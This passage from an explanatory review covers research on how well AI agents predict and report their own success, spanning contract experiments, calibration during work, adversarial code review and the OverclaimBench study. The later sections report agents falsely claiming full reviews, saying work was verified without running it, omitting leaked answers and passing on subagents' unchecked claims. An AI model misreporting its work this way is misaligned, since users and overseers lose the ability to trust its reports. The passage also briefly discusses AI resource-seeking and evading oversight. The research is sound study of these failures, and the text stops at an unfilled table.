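The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so the researchers replaced any task whose result was different for those models. Each sequence had nine contracts, and each model went through all $2^9 = 512$ possible sequences of the two kinds of task once. Half of the contracts at each position were therefore solvable, regardless of which contracts came before.

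This makes it easy to work out what different policies would earn:

| | Profit on a solvable task | Profit on an unsolvable task | Average profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1 dollar | −1 dollar | 0 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept 80% of solvable and 40% of unsolvable tasks | 80 cents | −40 cents | 20 cents |
| Perfect foresight | 1 dollar | 0 | 50 cents |

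A contractor that accepts every contract gains a dollar on half of them and loses a dollar on the other half, so it earns nothing on average. With perfect foresight, it would accept only the solvable half and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

Over the nine contracts, GPT-4.1's estimates stayed high despite its failures, it kept accepting about as many contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to decline about half of the offers, as a contractor with perfect foresight would, and its profit had risen. Profits also rose substantially for the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. But no model became fully realistic, and every model's average estimate was still above 50% at the end.

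### More caution, but little more discrimination

Claude Sonnet 3.5 earned more, but its ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, measured by AUROC, did not improve over the nine contracts. The other models whose profits rose improved only slightly on this measure. These models earned more mainly because they accepted fewer contracts.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives 100 contracts, half of them solvable, one of two estimates:

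| | Solvable | Unsolvable | Estimate at first | Estimate after failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that look easier | 35 | 15 | 90% | 65% |
| Tasks that look harder | 15 | 35 | 70% | 45% |

At first, both estimates are above the 50% cutoff, so the model accepts all 100 contracts and earns nothing. After some failures, it lowers every estimate by 25 points. It now accepts only the 50 tasks that look easier, solves 35, fails 15, and makes 20 dollars. Its AUROC stays at 0.70 because the order of the estimates hasn't changed. Its average estimate is now 55%, so it is still overconfident.

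Someone who knows a model's record can get the same gain by setting a stricter cutoff for it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) simulated this in an earlier companion post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* Their software accepted a contract whenever the model's estimate was above a given cutoff. With GPT-4.1's estimates and a cutoff of 50%, the software accepted every contract, so it earned nothing. The best cutoff, 97%, earned about 10 cents per contract, a fifth of what perfect foresight would earn, so GPT-4.1's estimates contained some useful information, but not much.

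A better cutoff helped only when the mix of solvable and unsolvable tasks was fairly even. When solvable tasks were rare or very common, using the models' estimates earned no more than chance, even with the best cutoff. If only 10% of tasks are solvable, for example, a contractor has to tell the two kinds apart very well to make money, because it must accept solvable tasks at more than nine times the rate of unsolvable ones.

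The contract experiment is also weak evidence that a model knows its own particular limits, because the experiment left out the 676 tasks that some models had solved and others had failed. The remaining tasks were either easy for all the models or too hard for all of them, so a model could choose well just by recognising which tasks are hard for language models in general. Many of the probes in the previous section may have worked the same way.

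### Were the models' choices rational?

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made roughly rational decisions, given how likely they thought they were to succeed. On this view, they lost money because they overestimated their chances.

To test this, the researchers grouped the contracts by how much the model had earned or lost so far. In each group, they looked for the cutoff that best separated the contracts the model accepted from those it declined. Nearly all the decisions fit these cutoffs.

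The cutoffs also show how much each model seemed to dislike losses. Suppose gaining a dollar is worth $g$ to a model and losing one costs it $\ell$. At its cutoff $p$, accepting and declining are equally attractive:

$$pg = (1-p)\ell \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{\ell}{g} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At a cutoff of 50%, gains and losses count equally, and at 80%, a loss counts four times as much as a gain. All the models were risk averse, behaving as if losses counted for more than gains. This helps explain why Claude Sonnet 3.5 declined many more contracts after only a modest fall in its estimates.

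"Rational" is a fairly weak description here. The formula gives a positive ratio for any cutoff between 0 and 1, so a model with a steady cutoff will always look as if it prefers more money to less. A model that accepts almost everything will also fit some low cutoff. The models also wrote each estimate just before the decision, in the same reply, so the two were likely to agree.

The stakes were also fixed at one dollar either way. When Wang and colleagues raised the penalty for mistakes, their models hardly changed how often they answered. A model could produce both results if it had a fairly steady cutoff but didn't raise it when the penalty rose.

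Models may do better when someone works out the cutoff for them. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told four models to decline multiple-choice questions if their confidence was below a stated level, and the models used their confidence to follow the instruction. The researchers also changed the activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B. It declined less often when they shifted the activations towards high confidence and more often when they shifted them towards low confidence. This is good evidence that internal confidence affects decisions about whether to answer, but it doesn't show that the same is true of longer tasks.

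### What poor foresight means for risk

Barkan and colleagues argue that poor self-knowledge currently limits some of the harm that AI systems could do, including harm beyond cyberattacks. An agent trying to acquire money or other resources might waste what it has on tasks it can't complete. Poor self-knowledge would also limit a model that tried to evade human oversight, since people could notice a failed attempt.

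They also warn that this could change quickly. Overconfidence is the easier part to fix, because a person misusing a model could measure its past results and set a stricter cutoff. Future models might also learn from published research that language models tend to be overconfident. In the contract experiment, some models already became more cautious after a few failures.

The acceptance rule suggests that this protection would be weakest when an attacker loses little by failing, because $L/(G+L)$ is then close to zero and almost every attempt is worth making. Someone who can send a million fraudulent emails at little cost doesn't need to know which ones will work. Poor foresight offers more protection when an attacker has only one chance, or when the first failure would alert the target.

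### Do newer models predict better?

The most recent models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer among the most capable. Other models also made large errors in later tests, with some estimates too high and others too low.

Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to predict their success on 100 difficult repairs from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems that typically require changes to several files. Before predicting, an agent could read the code but not change or run it. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) used 93 easier repairs from SWE-bench Lite and gave the models only a description of the problem and the commands for checking a solution. The table compares average predictions with actual success rates.

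| | Easier repairs: predicted | Easier repairs: actual | Harder repairs: predicted | Harder repairs: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 81% | 99% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 64% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 (easier) and GPT-5.2-Codex (harder) | 63% | 81% | 70% | 35% |

Success rates were about 45 to 60 points lower on the harder repairs, but only Claude Opus 4.5 gave lower estimates for them, and only by 13 points. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts and tools, but the pattern looks like the hard-easy effect that Michael and colleagues found on exam questions. GPT-5.2's underconfidence on the easier tasks therefore doesn't indicate that OpenAI's models have become cautious in general.

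The tools an agent has can also change whether it looks overconfident. GPT-5.2 solved 37 of 50 easier repairs (74%) when it could run tests and revise its work, but only 24 (48%) in a simpler setup that allowed neither. Fradkin and Krishnan asked for estimates without describing the tools, and GPT-5.2's averaged 63%. This looked too low because they compared it with results from the setup with testing, but it would have looked too high against the simpler one.

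Discrimination was weak in both tests. On the harder repairs, the AUROC was 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures are uncertain because there were only 100 tasks. On the easier repairs, Fradkin and Krishnan compared each model's Brier score with that of a forecast that always gave the model's actual success rate, like Model A in the worked example. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly better than this forecast, and the other four models scored worse.

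Fradkin and Krishnan also used the estimates to bid for work in simulated auctions. A winning bidder earned at most one dollar for a success and paid two dollars for a failure, so it had to be more than two-thirds sure of success to expect a profit. GPT-5.2, whose average estimate was 63%, won only 5% of the auctions. It earned 0.6 cents per task, compared with the 38.5 cents it would have earned with perfect foresight. Gemini 3 Pro won 85% and earned 30 cents per task, the most of any model. Its overconfidence did little harm because it could solve about four in five of the tasks.

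The researchers then told each model its success rate and average estimate on the other tasks. The average estimate across the six models rose from 73% to 81%, close to the actual rate of 79%, and the average ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.062. But average profit hardly changed, from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task. Knowing its record can correct a model's overall confidence, but the model still has to predict which tasks it will fail.

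Overconfidence also appears outside software repair. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that eight models controlling an agent in simulated homes were overconfident when they forecast which parts of a household task they would complete. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports overconfidence on command-line tasks.

Some of the newest models make the opposite error on a related kind of forecast. In *rTaste* (2026), agents designed research experiments and predicted specific results. On average, GPT-6 Astra and three other models gave probabilities that were too high, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low. The agents' forecasts were not measurably better than those of a model that had read only the source paper and the written plans. Because the agents were predicting experimental results rather than their own success, their forecasts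 are only indirect evidence of self-knowledge.

### Predicting which open problems it can solve

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested predictions on unsolved research problems. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. The model had to choose problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. It then spent up to about three weeks on them, with access to the web, computing tools and parallel copies of itself.

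The researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model had predicted an average success rate of 62%, but it settled nine of the 87, or 10%, with computer-checked proofs.

| Estimated chance | Problems | Settled | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 | 0% |

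The estimates were far too high but still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. This figure is based on only nine successes, some of them closely related, since one argument settled two problems and another settled three.

The way the model chose the problems probably made it look more overconfident. If its estimates for open problems in general are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the estimates above 50% will include many that are too high. A mathematician who asks a model to suggest promising problems would see the same effect.

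The ranking could still save that mathematician a lot of wasted work. The model failed on 78 problems and settled nine, so attempting all of them would be worthwhile only if one solution made up for more than about 8.7 failed attempts. Among the 17 problems with estimates of at least 75%, it failed on 13 and settled four, which lowers that threshold to about 3.3.

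## Do agents judge their chances better during and after the work?

Agents often judge their chances no better during or after a task than before it, even though they have much more information by then. An agent repairing a program reads the code, tries a change and may run tests. A human programmer who had done this would usually predict the outcome better than one who had seen only the bug report. Agents' estimates do change as they work, but the changes often have little to do with whether the work will succeed.

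### What should happen to a good estimate

New information should pull the estimates apart, raising them on tasks that will succeed and lowering them on the others. The average should stay where it is. If a calibrated agent completes 40% of its tasks, its estimates average 40% at every stage. Here is an invented example with 100 tasks:

| | At the start | Halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 40% on all 100 tasks | 70% on 50 tasks, 10% on the other 50 |
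| Tasks that will succeed | 40 | 35 of the first 50, 5 of the other 50 |
| Average estimate | 40% | 40% |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.81 |

If the average changes over the same set of tasks, the agent must have been miscalibrated at one stage or the other.

### An estimate after every tool call

Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested this in their third experiment, using 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems reported in real software projects. The agent had up to 70 tool calls to fix each problem. After each call, it estimated its chance of succeeding with the calls it had left, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The researchers told the agent in the prompt that they were testing the accuracy of its estimates, not its success at the repairs.

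Barkan and colleagues tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models, counting different reasoning settings as separate models. They expected the models' estimates of their chances to improve as they became familiar with each task. All ten were overconfident. As they worked, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so.

Most of the OpenAI models became somewhat better at telling which tasks they would complete. The Sonnet models also improved at first, but by the later steps their AUROC had fallen below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. For example, a model might start at about 70% confidence on every task. After ten calls, it might be at 90% on the tasks it will complete and 75% on those it will fail, so its confidence helps distinguish them. If its confidence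 on the second group has risen to 90% by the fortieth call, it can no longer be used to tell the two groups apart.

Asking for a fresh judgement after submission partly reversed the decline, and several Sonnet models then distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better. But only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, did significantly better after submission than after their first tool call.

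Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes worse. Barkan and colleagues had also expected them to do better, since their training might encourage them to notice and correct mistakes. GPT-5.1 improved significantly between the first call and the end when its reasoning was switched off, but not at medium reasoning effort.

### Before, during and after a repair

The forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected before the 100 SWE-bench Pro repairs were part of a larger experiment, which separated the agent doing the work from the agent judging it. For each repair, one agent wrote a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Other agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success at different stages:

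- Before the work, the judge could read the problem and the existing code.
- During the work, it read the record of the attempt so far, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it saw the finished patch and could explore the changed code.

None of the judges could run the tests.

| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
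| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| *Actual success rate* | *35%* | *22%* | *27%* |

Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate fell after it saw the finished patch, but it was still 55 points too high. The other two models' averages were nearly the same as before the work. Across all models and methods, Kaddour and colleagues found that 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful repairs were below 30%.

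The AUROC figures suggest that the finished patch may even have made successes harder to tell from failures. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals where Kaddour and colleagues give them.

| AUROC | Before | After | After, told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

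All three models distinguished success from failure better before the work than in the ordinary review afterwards. This is suggestive at most, because the intervals overlap heavily, Gemini's difference is only 0.02, and three models would all lean the same way one time in four by chance. The safer conclusion is that the extra information brought no clear benefit.

### Doubt midway

The agents' estimates of their chances fell as the work went on, which Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". GPT-5.2-Codex's estimate fell in 71% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5's in 97%. These falls were little help in telling which attempts would fail, since the average estimates for successful and failed attempts stayed within five points of each other throughout.

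Claude's estimates of its chances fell slightly more in attempts that succeeded (an average of 46 points) than in those that failed (38 points), and its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Gemini was a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but this result rests on only 22 successful repairs. Cancelling attempts whenever Claude's estimate dropped sharply would have saved computing time, but it would have discarded good work at least as often as bad.

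Three-quarters of the way through the work, Claude's average estimate of its chances was 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%. When the judge saw the patch, the average rose to 61%. The repairs themselves don't explain this swing, so it probably comes from what the judge saw and how the question was worded. For example, the midway prompt asked about signs of confusion, and a record of failed commands and abandoned ideas contains many.

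The same difference may explain why Claude models' confidence fell here but rose in Barkan and colleagues' experiment. There, the agent doing the work gave the estimates itself, and its prompt didn't mention confusion. The models and tasks also differed, so the cause is uncertain.

### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

An ordinary review prompt asks whether the patch is correct. Kaddour and colleagues also tried an adversarial version, which told the judge to find problems, such as unusual cases the patch would not handle. The judge reported what it had found before giving its estimate.

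One repair was to the search feature of OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue. The site was supposed to return an identifier for books held by another digital library, Project Runeberg. The one-line patch added the identifier to the list of fields to fetch from the search database. The ordinary reviewer noted that this matched how the code handled other libraries' identifiers, and gave the patch an 85% chance of success.

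The adversarial reviewer followed the data one step further. After the program fetches the fields, another part of it builds the reply to the user from its own list, which did not include the new identifier. The user would therefore never see the identifier, even if the database returned it. This reviewer gave the patch a 25% chance of working, and it failed.

The instruction doesn't always work this well. On another repair, the estimate was 72% before the work, 78% during it and 92% afterwards. The adversarial reviewer found only minor concerns and gave 85%, but that patch failed too.

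Adversarial review reduced overconfidence in all three models. It may have lowered all estimates about equally, which would correct their overall level, or lowered the estimates for bad patches most, which would also improve discrimination between good and bad patches. The table shows how far the average estimate fell for each kind of patch.

| | ECE, ordinary review | ECE, adversarial review | Fall on patches that worked | Fall on patches that failed |
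|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 | 0.30 | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 | 0.53 | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by almost the same amount on patches that passed and patches that failed, so the reviewer was less confident but no better at telling them apart. The rescaling described earlier, which cut the ECE to 0.01, corrects the estimates better and takes less computation. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further on the patches that failed, as would be expected if the reviewer were finding real bugs, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

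Adversarial review also cost more than twice as much, at 52 cents per repair instead of 23, because the judge took nearly twice as many steps. A simpler precaution is to take the lower of the estimates made before and after the work. This reduced the ECE to 0.32 for GPT and 0.31 for Claude, but the AUROC was no better than an ordinary review's.

### Why a plausible solution can mislead its reviewer

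Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a patch shifts the judge's attention from how hard the task is to how reasonable the code looks. In one repair to the web browser qutebrowser, the patch had to use the exact name of a setting in another program. Before the work, the judge estimated a 45% chance of success and identified this name as the main risk. Afterwards, it described the logic as sound and raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

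An agent also tends to check its patch and submit it when it can find nothing more to fix, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones it missed. A reviewer built on the same model is likely to miss many of them too. This fits the earlier finding by Kadavath and colleagues that models judged their own answers less well than answers written by people.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes agents that settled on a method early and treated later steps as confirmation of it. One agent wrote that its system was in a strong state when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. Agents made statements like this after changing the code or launching a new run, before they had any results to support them.

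Commitment can't be the whole explanation, because the judges in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment had not written the patches. Nor can the explanation be that models favour work by the same model. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. Both judges rated GPT's patches higher, which may only reflect a real difference in quality, since GPT had the higher success rate overall.

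People have a similar problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with a coding agent whose code contained hidden defects. Their confidence in the final result didn't reliably show whether they had caught a defect. Time spent on the task was a better guide, since those who caught one worked substantially longer.

### Which information helps?

The judges in Kaddour and colleagues' study could only read, and running the code might have given them better evidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of tool by testing a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with each. They measured the model's confidence in its wrong answers to questions it got wrong both with and without tools.

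With web search, the model became more confident in its mistakes. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence rose from 88% without tools to 95% after training to use search. With a tool for running code, its confidence in wrong answers to competition maths problems fell from 97% to 87%, which is still very high. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives, since a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, while faulty code may produce an error.

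Error messages reveal only some mistakes. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) gave agents tasks in business software, where a misspelt field name causes an error but a poor business decision usually doesn't. The agents almost always considered their work successful, whether or not it was. Their training may have taught them that a task is finished once the code runs.

Knowing how the work will be judged may help agents predict their scores more than thinking for longer does. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents predicted their own scores and were overconfident on average. More reasoning had virtually no effect on the error in their predictions, but more information about the task reduced it.

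### Later models

Newer models still misjudge their finished work, though they no longer always err in the same direction. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, then predict their score out of 100 on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average, and their predictions had little relation to their scores. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, several times predicting a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50.

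Claude Opus 5 usually predicted too low a score, typically by more than 10 points. This may not reflect better judgement, because Opus 5 scored 96.8% overall, and predicting about 86 on every task would also have usually been too low. When Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt the programming language PHP, both recognised that the work had gone badly but still predicted about 70. The actual scores were 7 and 14.5.

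Yang, Wang and colleagues found more favourable results on household tasks. Before each attempt, the model listed which of the task's requirements it would meet and stated the chance that this list was exactly right. Afterwards, it listed the requirements it had met and stated its confidence again. A list could therefore be right even when the model failed the task.

| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
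|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

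All eight models judged the outcome more accurately after the work than before it, and calibration improved in nearly all of them. Discrimination hardly changed on average, rising in five models and falling in three. The models still tended to overestimate what they had achieved, even when they could see the final scene.

The models also overestimated their progress during the task, and increasingly so as they went on. In the last third of an attempt, they overestimated the share of the task completed by 11 to 22 points. Yang and colleagues had deliberately made some actions go wrong without an error message. In one case, the agent dropped a piece of bread it was supposed to eat. The model inferred from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread, although its hunger reading hadn't changed and the bread was visible on the floor. When a model reported false progress like this and revised its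 forecast at the same step, its estimate of final completion rose by an average of 31 points and became less accurate.

### An easy task or a good attempt?

The AUROC values are higher for household tasks than for software repairs, partly because the household tasks ranged from waving a hand to multi-step chores. A model can score well on such a mixture by recognising which tasks are simple. Hathidara (2026) points out in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that confidence during an attempt can be informative because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well, or because it is nearly over. Only the second requires the agent to judge its own work, and testing for it requires comparing several attempts at the same task.

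Hathidara did this with a Qwen2.5-7B agent in a text-based game of household chores. In the first three steps, the agent's confidence separated easy tasks from hard ones with an AUROC of 0.825. Between successful and failed attempts at the same task, the AUROC was only 0.606 (interval 0.515 to 0.696). In the software repair experiments, each model attempted each task only once, so the results can't separate recognizing a hard task from recognizing a failing attempt. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, found that activations recorded during coding tasks predicted success better than token probabilities did. As with other probes, some of that signal may reflect the difficulty of the task.

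Agreement between repeated attempts can also be used to estimate confidence. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested five models on customer service and other tasks that required tools. Among the methods that needed little computation, asking a model to judge the transcript of its own attempt was best in most cases. It worked better here than Kaddour and colleagues found for code review, perhaps because the model could also check the work against the company's written policy. But running the task three more times and measuring how much the attempts agreed was often more accurate. The uncertainty in these comparisons was large, and no method worked well for every model and task.

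## Are agents' reports of finished work true?

Agents' reports of finished work are often untrue. In one test, four out of five agents that had skipped files in a review either claimed to have covered everything or didn't mention the gap. In a sample of reports from real programming work, more than a third contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Some of these errors are misjudgements, like agents' overconfident estimates after a task. Others are harder to explain as misjudgements, because the agent's own record already shows that the claim is false.

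### Mistaken, unchecked or contradicted

An agent can be wrong about whether it succeeded. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to update a pull request, which is a set of changes proposed for a project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy, so the update never reached the pull request.

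An agent can also claim more than it checked. In another of their cases, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested whether it would start in a stand-in for its host program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

Finally, an agent can make a claim that contradicts the record of its own actions. Smyth and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to review 240 mathematical proofs. In one run, it opened a single proof, then reported that it had read all 240 in full.

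Only the pull request clearly shows a failure of self-knowledge. The agent with the plugin may have overestimated what its test showed, or it may have estimated this reasonably and worded its report too strongly. The agent with the proofs didn't need to estimate anything.

Some reports of finished work are both overconfident predictions and false accounts of what the agent did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, includes an example from the company's own work. The agent edited a workflow for revenue reports and checked its structure, but never ran it. It then told the user that the workflow was "verified end-to-end", and the workflow failed as soon as the user ran it. The agent's claim to have verified the workflow would have been false even if the workflow had run.

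Anthropic also tested whether agents admit seeing leaked answers they were not supposed to use. Even when instructed to report such leaks, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about 25% of episodes. Yet Claude models admitted seeing them in the vast majority of cases when asked directly. A model that can answer a direct question correctly has the information, so it is failing to report what it has when it leaves the leak out of its final report.

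### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, released in September 2026, to measure claims that an agent's record contradicts. It has five tasks:

- auditing the security of a billing service (100 files)
- reviewing the configuration of a company's computing infrastructure (100 files)
- deciding whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- checking a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
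- planning a software team's next round of work (519 files)

The agent writes a one-page brief and states how it scoped its review. The prompts do not pressure it to lie. Every proprietary model has a context window large enough to hold all the files for each task.

Eight proprietary and four open-weight models attempted each task 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. Software then compared the files with the text that the agent's tools had returned, and counted a file as opened if that text included even one line found only in that file.

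Agents opened every file in 32.1% of runs. Of the 774 incomplete reviews, agents claimed that 52.8% were complete, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and disclosed it in 19.6%. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading.

| | Opened every file | Incomplete: disclosed the gap | Incomplete: didn't mention it | Incomplete: claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
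| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
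| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |

When Claude Opus 5 had not read everything, it always either disclosed the gap or falsely claimed a full review. In one run, it said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the main group it had not read. In another, it said it had read all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", although it had never opened 46 of them.

Grok-4.6 rarely made such a direct false claim, and it was the most truthful of the twelve models if only explicit claims count. But it usually didn't mention what it had skipped. When omissions are counted too, Opus 5 was the most truthful, with 59% of its incomplete reviews misleading, compared with 76% of Grok-4.6's.

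A report can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but the agent had opened only 136 of them, and compiling a module doesn't show the agent what is in it.

### How far to trust these figures

OverclaimBench counts a file as opened even if the agent saw only part of it, which favours the agents. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol saw part of all 240 proofs but only 57% of the lines, and reported that it had read all 240. This run counted as a complete review. In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines. Only 19.3% of all runs covered every line, so under a stricter rule more reviews would have counted as incomplete, and probably more claims as false.

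Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each report disclosed a gap, using the report and a list of the files the agent had and hadn't opened. Smyth and colleagues had it judge each incomplete review eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had made a false claim or only omitted the gap, a distinction that would not change the total number of misleading reviews.

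This shows that the judge is consistent, but not that its verdicts are correct, because the paper doesn't compare them with human verdicts. The paper quotes 17 runs as examples. For three combinations of task and verdict, the researchers found no run clear enough for a reader to agree with the label immediately, so some labels are probably debatable.

The choice of tasks is a bigger reason for caution. Simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the researchers made them larger and more complicated. They did most of this while testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models. OverclaimBench is good evidence that current agents misreport long, tedious work, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary reports are misleading.

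### What the false claims hide

The researchers planted one to four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%.

The unread files explain most of this difference. Agents reported 83% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines, and 2% when they hadn't. Agents that disclosed their gaps missed even more defects, 76.8%, partly because many of those runs were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to spot. But a user who reads that 113 proofs remain unchecked knows that someone still has to check them, which a false claim of completeness would hide.

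### Do subagents help?

An agent can divide a large job among subagents, which are additional copies of a model that each do one part and report back. Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with the three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models, requiring subagents in half and forbidding them in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
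| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews (out of 600) | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all reviews | 46% | 31% |

They conclude that subagents increase coverage but don't improve honesty. The fourth row supports this, but it compares different sets of reviews. Subagents turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones, and those still incomplete may have had smaller gaps that were easier to overlook. For Claude Opus 5, only six incomplete reviews remained. Overall, a user would have received about a third fewer misleading reports with subagents (last row).

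When an agent delegates work, it sees what its subagents report back but may not see which files they opened. If a subagent falsely reports that it read its share, the main agent may repeat the error without any contrary evidence in its own context. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

### Reports from real programming work

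In a November 2026 study, Yang and colleagues examined reports that agents had written for developers during real work. They sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a set of sessions from public software projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs. They compared each report with the agent's earlier actions and labelled a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if the claim went beyond what the record could support.

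Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. But a typical report makes several claims, and the researchers' later results on 2,356 of these claims imply that about one in five was unfaithful. They caution that the 37.24% figure describes this sample and doesn't estimate the rate for all of SWE-chat. The sessions date from the first four months of 2026, and nearly all used Claude models that newer ones have since replaced.

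To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers categorized a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. A few claims belong to more than one category.

| | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
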